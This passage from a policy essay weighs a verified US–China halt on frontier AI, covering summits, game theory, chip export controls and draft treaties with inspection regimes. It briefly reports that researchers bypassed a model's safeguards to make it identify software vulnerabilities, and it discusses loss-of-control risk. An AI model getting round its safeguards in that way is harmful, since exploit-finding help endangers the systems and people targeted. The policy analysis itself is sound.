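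Singer thinks Beijing's refusal probably reflects the state of its relations with Washington, and that it may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That is a guess, but Beijing's answer in September is weak evidence of how it would respond if Washington offered to stop on equal terms. Beijing turned down a slowdown that an American company had devised, that came with export controls, and that the American president had already rejected.

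### The summits of May, September and November

While the companies argued about slowing down, the two governments had already begun to talk. When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes these as the first under Trump. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, both governments have mainly used their trade negotiators to handle AI because the negotiators already meet regularly, so the talks are likely to lean towards trade matters such as export controls.

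Xi came to Washington in late September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The agenda included AI, Iran, coal and easing tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). The governments set up a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

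Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody has said publicly which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would be of little use for policing a halt, since each government would hear only what the other chose to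 report.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in China, which was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement Bessent described resembles an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it".

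The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents, and to keep people involved in one use of AI, but none of this limits development. Either could double the size of its largest training run tomorrow without breaking these commitments. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

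### Which game are they playing?

Game theory helps show what would have to be true for a halt to work. Suppose the American and Chinese governments can each either stop or race. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the American ranking of that outcome and the second is the Chinese, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Prisoner's dilemma | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
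| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other stops. The United States does better by racing whether China stops (a payoff of 4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same goes for China, so both race, although both would prefer a joint halt to a race. A promise to stop is worth little because each side would gain by breaking it.

| Assurance game | China stops | China races |
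|---|---|---|
| US stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other does. But a government that expects its rival to race will race too, so the two can end up in a race that neither wants.

If we treat the rankings as amounts and let p be the probability that China stops, then stopping is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to the United States, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stopping is the better choice when p is greater than one half. If stopping alone were a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, p would have to be greater than five sixths. In that case, a government could sincerely want a joint halt, believe that its rival would probably stop, and still race.

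The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game matters a great deal to Stop AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. In a prisoner's dilemma, an American halt only gives China its favourite outcome. In an assurance game, if the United States stopped first, and China could see that it had stopped and couldn't easily restart, China would do better by stopping too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). A plan to win in America first makes sense in that game, perhaps without any uprising in China.

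Even a prisoner's dilemma allows cooperation if the game repeats. Suppose each side stops for as long as the other does, and races permanently once it catches the other cheating. A side that cheats gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later one, while a side that keeps its word gets 3 every time. Neither side gains by cheating if both value the next round at least half as much as the present one. This works only if cheating is detected quickly and there is a next round. If a few months of secret work could win the contest outright, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating.

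The real rankings may not match either table. Trump's remarks suggest that he might prefer an open race, which he expects to win, to a joint halt. If so, reassurance would not persuade him to stop. The two countries may also rank the outcomes differently, since a joint halt today would preserve America's lead over China. Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. That threat would make racing less attractive to China, whereas Amodei's proposal would have made stopping less attractive by letting the gap widen.

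The refusals of September 2026 can't show which game this is, because under both tables each side races if it expects the other to race. Statements in favor of cooperation can't show it either, since even a government that intends to cheat wants its rival to stop and so has reason to sound willing.

How a government responds to inspection would be better evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government wants to inspect its rival and avoid inspection itself. In an assurance game, it has much more to gain from letting inspectors in, because the other side doesn't believe it (though it might still want to protect military secrets). Another telling sign would be a government holding back its own companies' best models for safety reasons, at some disadvantage to itself and without waiting for its rival. The most direct test would be a public offer to stop if the other side verifiably does.

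How a government ranks the outcomes depends on which danger it fears most. If it most fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage, racing alone looks like victory, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it most fears that the race will end in a system nobody can control, racing alone no longer looks like victory, and a joint halt ranks first. Convincing evidence that AI is uncontrollable could therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both governments prefer a joint halt. An incident channel might eventually contribute to that change if each government used it to tell the other what had gone wrong.

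### Does China want AGI at all?

Many specialists on China doubt the tables' assumption that both countries want to build the same thing. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and treat it somewhat like computers and the internet, as a technology that becomes more powerful as it spreads through society.

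Official documents support Chan. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which it would probably have to do for a serious national AGI programme. Chinese developers also have less funding. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

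Some evidence points the other way. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models, which would suggest that it has begun to see them as a national security asset. China's armed forces want AI that lets them decide faster than an enemy, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. David Edelman, who appeared alongside Chan and also rejects the race label as too simple, thinks racing is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into US policy. He says the race is more of an after-the-fact justification in the United States.

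A preference for applications offers limited reassurance, because Chinese companies could reach a dangerous level of capability while trying to build useful products. A model that can run a factory or speed up drug discovery has to be capable and general, and Chinese companies are only months behind the best American models even though China has no national AGI programme. After an American halt, these companies would also be at the frontier, whether or not Beijing had planned it.

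Still, China's priorities affect how fast it would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China works to catch up on chips and expects to do best in applications. A fast follower would slow down after an American halt, as in Gan's baseline. These priorities also suggest that Beijing might give up less under a treaty against AGI than Americans assume, provided that the treaty did not restrict factory robots or medical models.

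### A story told by American companies

Some critics argue that the race exists largely because American firms said it did. In January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war. Transformer traces this kind of appeal back to 2017, when Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an AGI version of the Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that regulating facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing, said it would let China take the lead.

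This story helps companies win contracts and avoid regulation, but that doesn't make it false. Chinese models are close behind, and the gap would matter even without the lobbying. The history is better evidence about American politics than about whether the story is true. It explains why a claim about Chinese intentions became a standard reply to domestic safety laws, including some that would barely slow anyone down.

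In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the idea that AI development is a race. Like Prasad and Welch, they argue that it has no finish line. They add that a leader who speeds up also helps competitors advance, as when DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models. They conclude that a temporary lead brings only small rewards, and that the only way to win permanently would be to cripple or conquer the rival.

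Prasad and Welch think that even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it could overcome nuclear deterrence, and they expect diminishing returns to limit how far AI can speed up its own development. OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience since the summer of 2026 counts against that expectation. Arbel and Tokson's argument about deterrence is stronger, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds a good question for Amodei: if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances, why assume that the United States would still control it? But Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues.

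Arbel and Tokson's most useful point for campaigners is that belief in a race can create one. Each country invests because it fears the other, and each takes the other's investment as proof that it was right to be afraid. That is the bad outcome of the assurance game, and talk of a race makes it more likely by lowering p, the probability each side assigns to the other stopping. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference made a similar complaint, saying that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

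Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

### Warnings about loss of control

Xi had publicly raised the same danger four months earlier. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and to always keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further and warned of human extinction.

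Yet Xi's foreign ministry dismissed the call for a slowdown as fear-mongering within two months of his speech. Xi's warnings could be insincere, and they suit a government that wants a larger say in international rules. But they are also consistent with refusing to slow down, because his remedies for loss of control were laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which a country can pursue while developing AI as fast as it likes. Beijing appears to share Amodei's belief that careful development can be safe, but it hasn't said, as he has, that care requires going more slowly.

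Xi also wants a different group to set the rules for AI. Just before the conference, 29 countries, including Russia and Pakistan, signed an agreement with China to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In his speech, Xi objected to countries "overstretching" national security in AI, a familiar complaint about American technology restrictions (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Amodei's plan kept those restrictions and started with an agreement among democracies, so Beijing had two reasons to refuse it that were unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

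MIRI compiled its memo to show that China is open to cooperation, so it had reason to include any offer to stop. The memo lists no Chinese official who proposed slowing or halting development, even on condition that the United States did the same. In the closest statement, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that he wanted mankind to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". This sentence is probably the basis for PauseAI's claim that China raised the possibility of a pause there. But a government could have the ability to stop AI and still develop it at full speed until it decided that the moment was critical.

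## US controls on chips and model access

China hasn't offered to slow its AI development, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow it by restricting the chips that Chinese developers can buy. These export controls are the most direct attempt so far to hold back another country's AI, and a unilateral American halt would probably depend on them.

### From blanket restrictions to case-by-case licences

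The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, started with advanced computing chips and the machines that make them. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory AI chips need), more machines and some software. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that Trump's first administration asked which Chinese companies might obtain a technology, while Biden's looked for the points in the supply chain that limited what China could build. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covered some model weights. In May, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote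 Access* (2026).

Trump's policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had built for China to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Three months later the administration let sales resume. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent.

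On 13 January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including that shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received and that an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits. The H200 was about 18 months behind them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*.

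After that, it was mostly Beijing that kept the chips out. By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China began approving imports case by case in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several big internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

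US policy on chip sales to China was hard to read that month. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. On 16 November BIS released a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. A day later Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not explain why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

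### How a chip control is meant to work

A country's compute comes from chips it imports, makes or rents abroad. Restricting exports of finished chips reduces imports, and restricting exports of chipmaking machines limits domestic production. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints circuits too fine for older machines to make efficiently, and China can't buy the machines that do this.

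A developer short of compute can't do the largest training runs. It also runs fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to make training more efficient, and it can serve fewer customers, so it has less money to develop the next generation of models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, argues that these effects compound, especially now that AI models, which need chips to run, do part of the research.

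The same paper cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. But research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. In Gan's model of a US halt, a programme needs about four times the compute to work twice as fast, so a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would work at about 30 per cent of the leader's speed. In Gan's baseline, the follower's own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed. Raising that to 30 per cent would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to roughly nine.

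### How Chinese companies get compute anyway

There is no reliable total for chip smuggling, since court cases cover only the schemes that investigators found. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, according to Anthropic. That one alleged scheme was worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, which came to $2.4 billion. Since 2024, US investigators have also been looking into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

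Renting restricted American chips was easier than buying them, and until recently it was legal, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on such chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

The November 2026 rule is supposed to close this gap. BIS measures capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At ordinary efficiency, those chips would take about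 a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the first limit Stop AI proposes, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious frontier project.

Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large project between sites. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether operators can find out who really owns their customers and on how freely BIS grants licences.

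BIS has been generous with licences so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed in November that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms allegedly backed by the Chinese military. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the licence conditions. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any.

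China's own chips supply less computing power than headlines about Huawei suggest. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, measured in total processing performance (TPP), and forecasts 2 per cent in 2027. That percentage could halve even if Huawei's output stayed level, provided Nvidia's doubled, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in a year. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and, on the US side, the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, so its choice of figures deserves some caution.

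Chinese developers can also get more from each chip by improving their algorithms, or save on research by distilling American models. American companies can use better algorithms too, and have more chips to run them on, so efficiency gains don't necessarily narrow the gap between the US and China. But they do reduce the compute China needs to reach a given level of capability.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

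We can't measure directly what the controls have achieved, because nobody can observe a China that had been free to buy whatever chips it wanted since 2022. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. People on opposite sides can cite this gap as evidence that the controls failed, because China is so close, or that they worked, because China would otherwise have caught up.

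Cai argues that the restrictions failed to keep Chinese models away from the frontier, citing Kimi K3. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are close to the frontier because of talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic may be right, but its explanation would fit almost any result, since the company could attribute even a narrowing gap to leaks in the controls.

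Chinese companies' actions are better evidence. They rent data centres in other countries, and somebody apparently went to the trouble of diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers, so the shortage must be hampering them. Anthropic also reports that executives at leading Chinese developers describe compute as one of their main constraints. On the other hand, Beijing left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it doesn't regard the shortage as an emergency. If I estimated the delay in months, my estimate would be no more reliable than anyone else's, because such numbers depend on assumptions about how China would have developed without the controls.

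The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. Anthropic forecasts that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to an American AI model rather than a chip. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to block access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

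Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new safeguard. Mythos 5 returned only for approved organisations.

Campaigners can be encouraged that Washington took the most capable public model in the world out of use within hours, without a new law. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", which is close to what some campaigners want. But the order, which stopped people from using two models, did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. Its legal basis for anything permanent was also weak. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown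 and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export controls suit defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but are a poor fit for a service already in public use.

Chinese developers kept releasing models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Both companies must have started work long before the order, so we can't judge from those 19 days whether withholding American models slows Chinese ones. The order did give foreign customers a reason to switch away from American models. President Macron of France warned Trump at a summit that month that a US power to cut off access would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Nobody can cut off access to a Chinese model that customers have already downloaded, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How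 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The November rule also removed the Biden-era control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A government that wanted to stop a company from moving its research abroad during a halt would need to restore a similar control.

### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that banning chip sales to China pushes it to build its own, while selling to it keeps it dependent on American chips. The White House has made a similar case. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own industry anyway, and that selling it chips only gives it "a big boost" during the years this will take, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both men have money at stake, since Huang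 wants to sell to Chinese companies and Amodei competes with them.

Amodei's argument has some historical support, because Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the 2022 controls. Huang can point to Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which fell from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. But a seller's share will fall when its government bans its best products. The H200 is the closest test of Huang's argument. When Washington offered China good chips, Beijing rationed them and steered companies towards domestic ones, so sales no longer seem to create much dependence. Beijing might have been less wary without the previous three years of controls.

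Cai doubts that pressure automatically makes China stronger. She expects higher costs first, then substitution, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. She thinks the pressure could entrench the gap if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work or settle for inferior substitutes.

The damage to diplomacy is easier to see. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for testing dangerous models and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Two Fudan researchers, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, replied in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) that the safety proposals were partly a way to burden smaller competitors and the chip proposals an attempt to win favour in Washington. The proposals could benefit Amodei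 and still be right. But a Chinese official who likes the safety rules has to explain the chip restrictions to colleagues, and Beijing's response in September suggests that this is hard to do.

### If American companies had already stopped

If the US unilaterally halted frontier research, its 11-fold advantage in compute would matter little compared with how much compute China has in absolute terms and how fast that amount grows. Gan's equation gives a rough idea of how much controls could still achieve by slowing this growth. The table shows the results for a follower that gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader and for one that was keeping pace by itself. The figures are months after the halt, and those in the last two rows come from solving the equation with slower growth.

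| Growth in research speed from added compute | Dependent follower draws level | Dependent follower reaches the top of the index | Self-reliant follower draws level | Self-reliant follower reaches the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year (Gan's setting) | 12 | 48 | 6 | 24 |
| Doubles every two years | 13 | 74 | 6.5 | 32 |
| None | 15 | 257 | 7 | 52 |

Controls barely change when China catches up, because a few months is too short for slower growth to matter much. They have a far larger effect on when China reaches the most dangerous systems. The 257 months shouldn't be taken as a forecast, since China makes its own chips and would keep improving its algorithms. Still, the pattern suggests that controls would help people who fear an uncontrollable system more than people who want to preserve an American lead, although the second group does most of the campaigning for them.

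The controls would be harder to keep in place if American companies stopped training frontier models, because Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for Chinese customers. Nvidia made $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026, and its licensed sales to China equalled about 2 per cent of that. It can do without Chinese customers while American companies buy so much. The current H200 licence conditions would partly counteract the loss of American demand, because they cap the quantity sold to China at half the quantity sold in the US, so the cap would fall as American purchases fell. But the government could quickly change those conditions.

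The US would also need its allies to cooperate, because the chip supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Companies there would have to keep refusing Chinese orders after losing some of their American business. Washington would have to convince these allies that nobody should build AGI, since it could no longer argue that the controls protected a joint lead.

### Trading chips for restraint

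The United States could also offer to lift its controls in exchange for a Chinese halt. Beijing would have to believe that the controls would stay if it refused and end if it agreed, and Washington's record makes both hard to believe. Washington tightened and then relaxed the H20 restrictions within three months, and it allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue. The published conditions bar military use but don't limit what buyers may train. Amodei's coalition is open to countries that meet its standards, but one standard is rejecting AI-powered repression, so to join, the Chinese government would have to change how it rules as well as how it develops AI.

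The H200s in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing wouldn't concede much for older chips. Chipmaking machines would be a more tempting offer, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has called the controls on them crucial to America's edge. Offering them would also be risky, because if the deal collapsed, China would still have an industry that could keep producing chips, whereas chips themselves become obsolete in a few years.

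Any compute offered as an incentive also gives the recipient the means to cheat. Renting out compute would be safer than selling chips, because the owner can monitor how much a customer uses and cut off access. BIS could in principle use its new licences to let Chinese companies rent large amounts of capacity abroad for medical or industrial models, on condition that they accept limits on training. But that would only cover the chips in those data centres, and the United States would still need a way to find out what China was doing with its chips at home.

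## Two draft agreements for a joint US–China halt

Under any deal that traded American chips for Chinese restraint, each government would wonder what the other was doing in its data centres. Two groups have worked out in detail how the governments could find out. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would keep anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, a year-by-year story of a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

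Neither government has taken up either draft, and the dialogue the two countries set up in September doesn't limit development. MIRI concedes that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist, and suggests building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### A ban and a speed limit

The MIRI draft bans any AI training run above 10²⁴ computing operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit was strict even when MIRI chose it, since DeepSeek had already used three times as many operations to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt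 uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Because better methods get more out of the same number of operations, the draft also bans research on more powerful ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips.

Plan A allows far more AI development. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, but their companies keep training new models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In 2035 both countries pause at about the level of the best human experts, confine these systems to guarded data centres, and put them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Development restarts in 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios'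 *First look* (2026) that the transition should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Campaigners who want no AGI at all would not get their way under Plan A, because by 2035 both countries would have AGI and be running millions of copies. The AI Futures Project also includes a much longer shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative, and said in the online discussion of its announcement that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

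The groups disagree about how long a pause can last. Alexander expects any deal to collapse eventually, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did, and wants to use the time while it holds. MIRI replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare to wait decades. Both may be right, in which case no agreement would last long enough for researchers to solve alignment.

Alexander argues that China would sign because it is behind the US and would benefit from an enforced tie. For the same reason, the deal is harder to sell in Washington, and MIRI lists the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of its draft.

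### Who would inspect what

Both plans start by counting chips, which are the easiest part of AI development to trace. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, one Dutch company makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory they use.

Under the MIRI draft, each country has 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it, and bring it into a declared site. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s. Each country updates its register every 90 days and gives two weeks' notice before it moves a chip. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. A technical body coordinates this work and answers to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United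 States and China. Before any training run that needs permission, inspectors from both countries review the code and data on site, and either country can refuse it.

Inspectors also have to tell what a chip is being used for. Training a model, at least with the methods of 2025, requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables can run models for customers but can't do large-scale training. Inspectors could also measure electricity, heat and network traffic, or ask the operator to declare each job and then rerun some of the jobs to check the results. If inspectors still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

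Plan A moves nearly all chips to sites that both countries audit. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), it would take a few years of serious effort, and governments would have to build special monitoring hardware for data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust to check computations without revealing their contents. MIRI uses an estimate of two to five years for tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves, and would rely on human inspectors until then. These tools could be ready for a deal in 2029 if somebody funded them soon.

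One assumption in the MIRI draft is already out of date. MIRI assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to speed up AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. A year later, Amodei said that models were helping with AI research and gave this as a reason to slow down. Inspectors would now have to monitor how people use existing models, which MIRI expected to be much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists some possible ways to do this, such as scanning models' output for banned research or restricting chips to approved models.

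### Catching a breakout

The MIRI draft relies on spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to reveal a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by a country that had agreed to stop. Each country promises not to interfere with the other's surveillance, including its satellites, and members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

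The surprise inspections have a serious flaw. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. China could therefore veto an inspection in China, and the United States could veto one at home. A ruling that either had broken the agreement would need the same unanimity. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, gives the suspect no right of refusal, though no country has ever demanded such an inspection. (The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors at all.)

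If the Council is deadlocked, the draft allows any member with credible evidence of a breakout to act alone, through cyberattacks, the seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. That member should try sanctions first if there is time, explain publicly what it is doing, and stop once the danger is over. The other members promise not to retaliate. A country may leave the agreement legally, but it has to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines.

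Plan A uses a similar threat, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each side keeps its newest computers where the other can reach and destroy them, so a country that breaks the deal loses the chips it would need to benefit from cheating.

The plan depends on this threat because countries keep building data centres while they hold AI back. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with the extra compute and move much faster than if nobody had signed. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If racing today were 99 per cent likely to cause extinction, a faster race later could hardly be worse. But if the risk today were only 10 per cent, because a shortage of chips kept progress slow, a failed Plan A could do great harm.

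### Why a pause weakens with time

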